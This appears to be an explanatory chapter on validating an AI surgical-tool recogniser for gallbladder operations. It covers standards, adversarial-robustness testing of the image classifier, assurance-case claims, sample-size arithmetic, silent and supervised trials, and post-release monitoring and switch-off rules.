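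Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack this way, because there is no record of how often attackers perturb surgical video. A team can still follow the FDA's advice to consider how easy an attack is to carry out. For the clinic that submits its own recording, the team can measure how often a transfer attack succeeds and how much skill it takes, without knowing how many clinics would try it.

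AAMI 34971 is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It gives examples of hazards such as biased data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after release. It helps a team think of risks that a conventional software review might miss, but it doesn't add requirements to ISO 14971.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, describes three approaches: statistical tests, trials in which people judge the results, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how a network behaves. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. A team can try to prove stability, for example, which means that the network's answer stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs.

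The linear hook classifier from earlier shows what such a proof involves. Its output was 2.2, and changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 could lower that by at most 0.61. The output stays at or above 1.59, a score of 0.83, so no attack of this size can remove the label at a threshold of 0.5. If each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, the output could fall to −0.22 and the proof fails. For a deep network, the proof has to calculate the range of possible values through every layer, and that range often becomes too wide to prove anything useful about a full-size frame.

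### No numerical pass mark

Neither Article 15 nor section 524B sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, and no regulator appears to have set either for medical images. ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide which risks are acceptable, and ISO/IEC 24029 doesn't specify how robust a medical classifier has to be.

Setting a single number for all devices would be a mistake. A perturbation that is hard to see on a photograph may be large enough to erase a faint object on a CT scan. A limit on how far accuracy may fall could also favor a classifier that was hardly better than guessing before the attack.

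Without a fixed test, manufacturers can choose the conditions that suit their product. In a transfer test, for example, where attacks are built on a substitute network and then tried on the product, a manufacturer could truthfully report only the result for the substitute whose attacks did the least damage.

Special controls for one type of device would be a reasonable middle course. For software that reads laparoscopic video, the FDA could require results for attacks at several stated budgets, made with more than one substitute network, and results on video from a hospital that supplied no training data. It wouldn't have to set a pass mark at first. Results measured the same way would let reviewers and hospitals compare products and give the agency evidence for choosing a pass mark later.

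## Deciding whether a surgical tool recogniser is ready for clinical use

Imagine a hospital that removes about ten gallbladders a week. A supplier offers it a recogniser that names the seven Cholec80 tools in live video. The operating-room coordinator wants it to predict when each operation will end, so that staff can send for the next patient. The surgeons want it to warn them if scissors come into view before anyone has used the clipper, because cutting an unclipped duct or artery can cause a bile leak or bleeding. Both kinds of use are realistic. *Computer vision in surgery* (2022), an overview of the field, lists preventing misapplied clips and improving staff readiness among the possible benefits of live video analysis.

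The hospital and its results are invented, and every threshold below is illustrative. A real team would set its own with its surgeons.

### One mistake, two consequences

Both uses depend on spotting the clipper. When it first appears, the scheduling software estimates the time left from how long earlier operations took after that point. The warning software records that clipping has begun, and then gives no warning when the scissors appear.

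Suppose the recogniser mistakes a grasper for a clipper five minutes into an operation. The coordinator gets an estimate that is much too early and corrects it with a phone call to the operating room. In the warning system, the same mistake switches off the warning for the rest of the operation, and the surgeon sees nothing unusual.

| | Estimating the end | Warning the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | a patient waits, or staff stand idle | the surgeon cuts an unclipped duct or artery |
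| Time to correct an error | minutes | under three seconds |
| Tolerable error (illustrative) | more than ten minutes out in up to 20% of operations | silent when needed in under 1% of operations |
| Main tests | timing on the hospital's own operations | new hospitals, corruption, attacks, faults and surgeons' behaviour |

A low error rate per frame can still cause too many false warnings. If the recogniser falsely reports a clipper in 0.1% of frames, errors are independent, and 1,000 frames come before the real clipping, at least one false report would occur in about 63% of operations. Requiring detections in three consecutive frames would help less than independence implies, because errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames. The team therefore has to count errors over whole operations.

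To pass the scheduling test, the software's estimates must be within ten minutes for at least 87 of 100 consecutive operations. If only 80% of its estimates were that accurate in the long run, it would reach 87 less than 5% of the time. Its estimates must also be more accurate than the hospital's existing schedule, since a tool that predicts no better than the average duration isn't worth installing. An intruder could disrupt the estimates but has little to gain, and staff can go back to telephoning if that happens.

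### Seven claims and how to refute them

The warning needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team divides the argument into claims and sets an acceptance rule for each before seeing any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to dismiss each failure as unusual. The team also writes down what evidence after release would overturn a claim that passed.

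| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance rule (illustrative) | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the warning only as intended | usage logs | at least 95% of uses fit the stated purpose | surgeons relying on it in excluded operations |
| The team has identified the serious hazards | review by surgeons, nurses and engineers | every serious hazard has a control and a test | a harmful failure that nobody listed |
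| It works at new hospitals | operations from hospitals that supplied no training video | no failures in 299 operations | a later sample with a failure rate clearly above 1% |
| It copes with corruption | staged smoke, blood and low light, plus a fogged lens kept out of development | scissors recall falls by at most five points, and no false clipper | a common condition that causes confident errors |
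| It resists the attacks in the threat model | tampering and perturbation tests | it rejects every altered clip; with that check off, attacks at 4/255 silence under 10% of warnings | one successful attack within the threat model |
| It fails safely | 20 types of staged fault, ten times each | "not monitoring" appears within one second every time | a fault that leaves the display looking normal |
| Surgeons still check for themselves | simulated operations with planted failures | they notice a missing clip at most ten points less often than unaided surgeons | surgeons who stop looking for the clip |

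The intended use has to be narrow enough to test. Here it covers planned operations in adults in which the surgeon closes the duct and artery with clips and cuts them with scissors. It excludes emergency operations. It also excludes operations in which the surgeon ties the duct with thread, because there would be no clipper for the recogniser to detect. Surgeons sometimes use scissors early to free tissue that has stuck together. A warning at that point would be useless even if the recogniser labelled the scissors correctly, so the team counts it as a false alarm.

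The team lists hazards by working backwards from the harm. An unclipped duct could go unnoticed because the recogniser missed the scissors or falsely recorded a clipper, because the video froze, or because the surgeon ignored the alarm after too many false ones. An alarm could also startle a surgeon during a delicate movement. Of these hazards, a test of tool accuracy would cover only the missed scissors and the falsely recorded clipper.

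### How many operations are enough

In the test at new hospitals, an operation counts as a failure if the recogniser misses the scissors or records a clipper before one appears, since either error could prevent a needed warning. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent operations would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 operations without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For other limits, the number of operations needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, or 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

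A good recogniser can fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 operations without a failure only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 473 operations, and the team has to choose it before starting. If the team plans for 299 operations, sees one failure and then continues to 473, a recogniser with a 1% failure rate gets two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

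Suppliers may prefer to count frames rather than operations, because there are far more of them. CholecT45 has 90,489 frames, but they come from only 45 operations, and frames from the same operation share a patient, a surgeon and a set of instruments. The correction used earlier for several images of one patient divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is about 2,011 frames per video. If we assume a correlation r of 0.05, the divisor is 101.5 and the dataset is equivalent to about 890 independent frames.

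Labelling all 25 frames in each second would hardly help, because the effective number of frames can't exceed the number of videos divided by the correlation r, which is 45/0.05, or 900. If r were 0.2, the effective number would be only about 225, so the team should estimate r from its own results. The figure of 890 applies only to questions about frames. For questions about operations, the sample size is 45, and no failures in 45 operations would support only a failure rate below 6.4%.

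Operations can also resemble one another. If ten surgeons each perform about 30 of the 299, and results for the same surgeon have a correlation of 0.02, the sample is equivalent to about 189 independent operations. Observing no failures then supports a failure rate below about 1.6% rather than 1%. The team can recruit more surgeons or test more operations.

The test labels must be reliable enough to check whether the recogniser meets the error limit. *ClipAssistNet* (Aspart, Bolmgren and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that warns the surgeon when the tip of the clipper is hidden. Three people labelled every test frame, and they disagreed on 18% of frames. On average, an annotator disagreed with both of the others on 6.8% of frames. Nobody could measure a 1% per-frame error rate with such labels. Annotators can more easily agree on whether a clipper appeared at any point in an operation,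 which is another reason to count operations rather than frames.

Equipment logs are no substitute for human labels. Qayyum, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, used labels taken from a surgical robot's record of its attached tools, some of which were out of view. If scissors were attached but out of view, a recogniser that correctly reported no scissors would be scored as wrong, while one that had learned which tools usually appear together might report scissors and be scored as right.

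The dangerous event, scissors appearing before any clip, is also too rare to collect. The team can edit the clipping step out of recorded operations and check that the warning sounds when the scissors appear. But the clips stay visible on the duct, and a network that has learned to associate clips with scissors may detect the scissors more easily than it would in a real emergency. The team should therefore also stage the event on artificial or animal tissue, with no clips in view.

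### New hospitals and poor pictures

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI for gallbladder surgery up to August 2026. One system it describes finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct, the gallbladder's outlet, and saves a short clip so reviewers can judge whether the surgeon had exposed the area safely. The clips were good enough to judge this in 91% of the original test videos but in only 75% of 144 videos from four centres.

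If the 299 test operations come from three hospitals, each supplies about 100. Finding no failures in 100 operations is evidence only that the failure rate at that hospital is below 3%, so the recogniser could be worse at one hospital even if it had no failures in all 299. The adopting hospital also needs its own test, because its camera or instruments may differ from those at all three hospitals.

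When testing on corrupted images, the team can concentrate on the errors that matter at each stage of the operation. Most smoke comes from the hook, which the surgeon uses to free the duct and artery before clipping them. The team should therefore use smoky frames mainly to test whether the recogniser falsely reports a clipper. Blood matters more when the surgeon brings in the scissors, because it can cover the blades.

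The recogniser may leave a frame unlabelled in thick smoke. But if it shows "not monitoring" for more than 5% of an operation, or at any time while the scissors are in view, the team counts that operation as a failure.

### Why no number of failed attacks proves safety

The threat model for live video includes an intruder on the operating-room network and an engineer at the supplier. The team defends against the engineer mainly by controlling software updates, and against the intruder mainly by having the camera's processor digitally sign every frame. Testers try to get the recogniser to accept altered, repeated and unsigned frames. They then switch off the signature check and run transfer and universal attacks, built on at least three substitute networks, to find out how much damage an intruder could do if the check failed.

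These tests can refute the claim but can't prove it. With changes limited to 4/255, each of the 154,587 colour values in a resized frame can take up to nine levels. That allows up to about 10¹⁴⁷⁵¹³ versions of a single frame, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

If 299 random perturbations all leave a label unchanged, the team can conclude, by the same arithmetic as for 299 operations, that fewer than 1% of random perturbations would change it. This doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker chooses perturbations deliberately and needs only one that works. Even a deliberate search can miss that one, as the single-step attack did for many images in Ma and colleagues' melanoma test.

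If one attack with fixed settings fails in all 299 operations, it would probably succeed in fewer than 1% of similar ones. This applies only to that attack and those settings, so the assurance case should name the attacks, budgets and substitute models tested, and the team should rerun the tests when somebody publishes a stronger method. A mathematical certificate would cover every change within its limit, but for a full-size frame that limit is currently too small to cover these attacks.

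If the recogniser fails the perturbation test, the claim does not hold as written. The hospital could still decide that signatures alone are enough, but it should then revise the claim openly, with its security staff's agreement, instead of dropping the test.

### When the warning fails to sound

When a warning system is silent, it looks the same whether the operation is going well or the software has crashed. If the video freezes on a frame without scissors, the recogniser can keep reporting "no scissors" for the rest of the operation, even if scissors appear. The display therefore needs to show that it is receiving new, signed frames. Testers unplug cables, freeze and delay the video, cover the lens and overload the computer. Testing many kinds of fault is more useful than repeating one, because software that handles a fault correctly ten times will probably do so again.

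The warning must come early enough for the surgeon to act on it. Suppose the blades close three seconds after the scissors come into view and the surgeon needs one second to react. A recogniser that reads one frame a second and warns only after three consecutive frames give the same result will sound the warning after two to three seconds, which is too late or barely in time. ClipAssistNet ran at 16 frames a second on a small computer. At that speed, three frames take less than 0.2 seconds, which leaves the surgeon about 2.8 seconds to react. But three frames so close together are almost identical, so waiting for them gives less protection against false alarms.

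If the warning fails to sound, nothing prompts the surgeon to look for the error. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, makes this worse. A surgeon who has worked with the warning for a year may stop checking for the clip and take silence as confirmation. Cosma and colleagues recommend that surgeons rely on their normal judgement when the output is missing or uncertain, and never take this as evidence that cutting is safe.

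They also describe an experiment in which surgeons interpreted recorded images with and without AI markings of the anatomy. The markings changed 26.9% of the answers, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes safer. That is about 19 safer changes and eight other changes per 100 answers. The net effect may well be good, but the other eight are a reason to study how surgeons respond to wrong markings. The experiment also took place outside the operating room, and the surgeons did not have to decide within three seconds.

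The hypothetical team tests the system in a simulator and makes some of its warnings fail on purpose. If unaided surgeons notice a missing clip 90% of the time, the team needs about 110 simulated operations per group for an 80% chance of showing that the system lowers that rate by no more than ten percentage points. It needs more operations if each surgeon performs several of them.

If the system gives too many false alarms, surgeons would soon ignore all its alarms. Suppose a surgeon reaches for the scissors too early in one operation in 1,000, and the system gives a false alarm in 5% of operations. Surgeons would then hear about 50 false alarms for each real one. Even to support that 5% limit, the team could accept false alarms in no more than eight of 299 operations.

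ClipAssistNet is one of the closest published systems to this warning. At a threshold that caught 95% of frames with a hidden tip, it also warned on 34% of frames with a visible tip. Aspart and colleagues say that about eight in ten warnings would be correct in most videos, but they base this on a median specificity of 81%, which is the share of visible-tip frames with no warning. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how often the tip is hidden.

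Better accuracy would not fully solve the problem. A surgeon reviewed 337 clipping actions for Aspart and colleagues and judged 67.7% of them safe. Their percentages imply that the clipper's tip was hidden before about 249 of the actions, and that about 142 of those were safe. Even a perfect detector would therefore have warned before most clips, and more than half of its warnings would have come before safe actions. Aspart and colleagues regard a visible tip as best practice and suggest using the detector for training, where frequent reminders are easier to justify.

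For the scissors warning, a silent on-screen message such as "clipper first seen at 10:42" might work better than a loud alarm. The nurse who hands over the instruments could spot a false record before passing the scissors, because they know whether the surgeon has had the clipper yet. The nurse could also ask "clips on?" before passing the scissors. A trial should compare the recogniser with this spoken check as well as with ordinary practice.

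### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the system analyses current patients but clinicians don't see its output, so a mistake can't affect care. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) show why a hospital should run one even after good test results. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on the original test images. In the silent trial, the model labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

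The AUC was low mainly because the new images were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 without retraining. The team had first suspected changes in the patients, who were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected raised the AUC only to 0.51. Even with the images saved as JPEGs, the model correctly cleared only 26% of the unobstructed kidneys at the preset threshold, so the conversion had not fully fixed the problem. After retraining on both sets of images, the AUC was 0.92 in a second silent trial.

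The best published example in live gallbladder surgery is much smaller. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes three operations in Strasbourg in November 2021, during which several networks recognised phases, instruments and anatomy at about 60 frames a second. The networks processed a secondary copy of the video, and the surgeons didn't see the predictions, so a malfunction couldn't disturb the operation.

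Mascagni and colleagues recorded no malfunctions, and all three patients went home the same day without complications. Nobody acted on the software's output, so the patients' good outcomes came from the surgeons' care. Three operations without a malfunction are compatible with a malfunction rate as high as 63%. The team described the predictions as high quality but reported no accuracy figures. The same Strasbourg research group had developed the networks, so this wasn't a test at a new hospital. The study showed that these networks can run fast enough in an operating room.

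There is no agreed length for a silent trial, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes the lack of formal guidance. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent evaluations of systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. At ten operations a week, the invented hospital needs 30 weeks to reach 299 operations. A hospital with three a week would need almost two years, so smaller hospitals have to pool their results.

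In these invented results, 91 of the first 100 operations had time estimates within ten minutes, compared with 62 for the existing schedule. Across all 299 operations, the warning system failed twice, both times because it falsely recorded a clipper in smoke. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 2.1%.

The hospital releases the scheduling tool and keeps the warning silent. The supplier can retrain the recogniser on smoky frames, but the team then needs 299 new operations to test it, because the old ones guided the retraining and are no longer an independent test.

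### A supervised trial

If the repaired warning passes, surgeons can start to see it in a small trial. An observer who isn't operating watches the output and can switch it off at once. The team records every warning, how the surgeon responded and how long the response took.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting this kind of early live study. It came from a consensus of 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. The items include the intended patients and users, the system's place in the patients' care and its expected effect on outcomes.

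Following the DECIDE-AI checklist makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make the system safe. Mascagni and colleagues followed it, but their surgeons never saw the system's output, so they could learn nothing about automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) points to two companion guidelines for a later randomised trial, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results.

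The IDEAL framework sets out five stages in which surgeons should test a new technique: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. IDEAL-D, the version for devices, adds a preclinical stage. For a tool recogniser, laboratory tests and silent running belong to the preclinical stage, the first supervised operations cover idea and development, a study with many surgeons is exploration, and a randomised trial is assessment. The framework is useful here because the warning and surgeons' skill with it will both change during the early stages, so a randomised trial that starts too soon would evaluate a version no longer in use a year later.

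Few systems have reached the later stages of testing. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues graded, 24 had reached only laboratory or internal testing, eight had tested on later cases or at other centres, six had reached the operating room and one had studied a system after release. None showed a benefit to patients. In one of the more advanced studies, software checked in real time whether surgeons had safely exposed the area around the duct. It agreed with the surgeons in 33 of the 34 operations where they had done so and in all six where they had not. Cosma and colleagues report the second result as 100% specificity, but with only six operations, the true figure could be as low as 61%.

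According to the clinical trial listing site TrialX, a randomised trial planned in Toronto would give ten surgeons or trainees, operating on 50 patients, either live AI guidance or standard practice. It would measure whether they reach recognised safety milestones. That is a sensible outcome because major bile duct injuries, which occur in only about 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals, are too rare for a trial of this size to compare. A trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%.

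### Monitoring, switching off and updating

After release, the scheduling tool is easy to monitor because each estimate can be checked when the operation ends. The hospital checks the estimates in blocks of 50 and switches the tool off if 11 or more are wrong by over ten minutes. This rule would wrongly switch the tool off in about 1% of blocks if the true error rate stayed at 10%, and would catch a rise to 30% in 92% of blocks. Each block takes five weeks, so the coordinator should also be free to stop using the tool sooner.

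A released warning would be much harder to monitor, because nobody would notice most of its silent failures. Staff could label 20 recorded operations a month and compare them with the recogniser's output. If the failure rate had risen to 5%, one month's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no failures, so staff would need three months of samples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

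The hospital therefore also needs to watch for causes of failure. It should check the recogniser before the next operation whenever there is a new camera, a change in compression or brightness, a new brand of clipper or a sudden shift in the recogniser's scores. A record of the file format would have revealed the problem in the kidney study immediately.

FUTURE-AI, a guideline published in the *BMJ* in 2025, supports this kind of record-keeping. It comes from 117 experts in 50 countries and has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the guideline's 30 practices include checking inputs and outputs continuously, auditing for drift, and logging both the predictions and the clinicians' decisions. Logged decisions would show whether surgeons are ignoring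 more alarms, which may be the first sign that they no longer trust the warning.

The rule for switching off the warning should be stricter than the one for scheduling. One confirmed silent failure, or one fault that leaves the display looking normal, is enough to suspend the warning until the team understands the cause. A named person in each operating room can suspend it without asking the supplier. Suspending it is safe only if surgeons can still work well without it, so they should regularly operate with it off.

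Each update needs a new test, including updates to the camera's processor. The team can run the new recogniser silently beside the old one and examine every operation on which they disagree. It should also repeat the fault and attack tests, since retraining can improve accuracy on clean video while making the recogniser easier to fool. Cosma and colleagues recommend matching the amount of retesting to the size of the change. A new display font needs a quick check, but new weights can change the answer on any frame, so the hospital should run the recogniser silently again before surgeons see its warnings.
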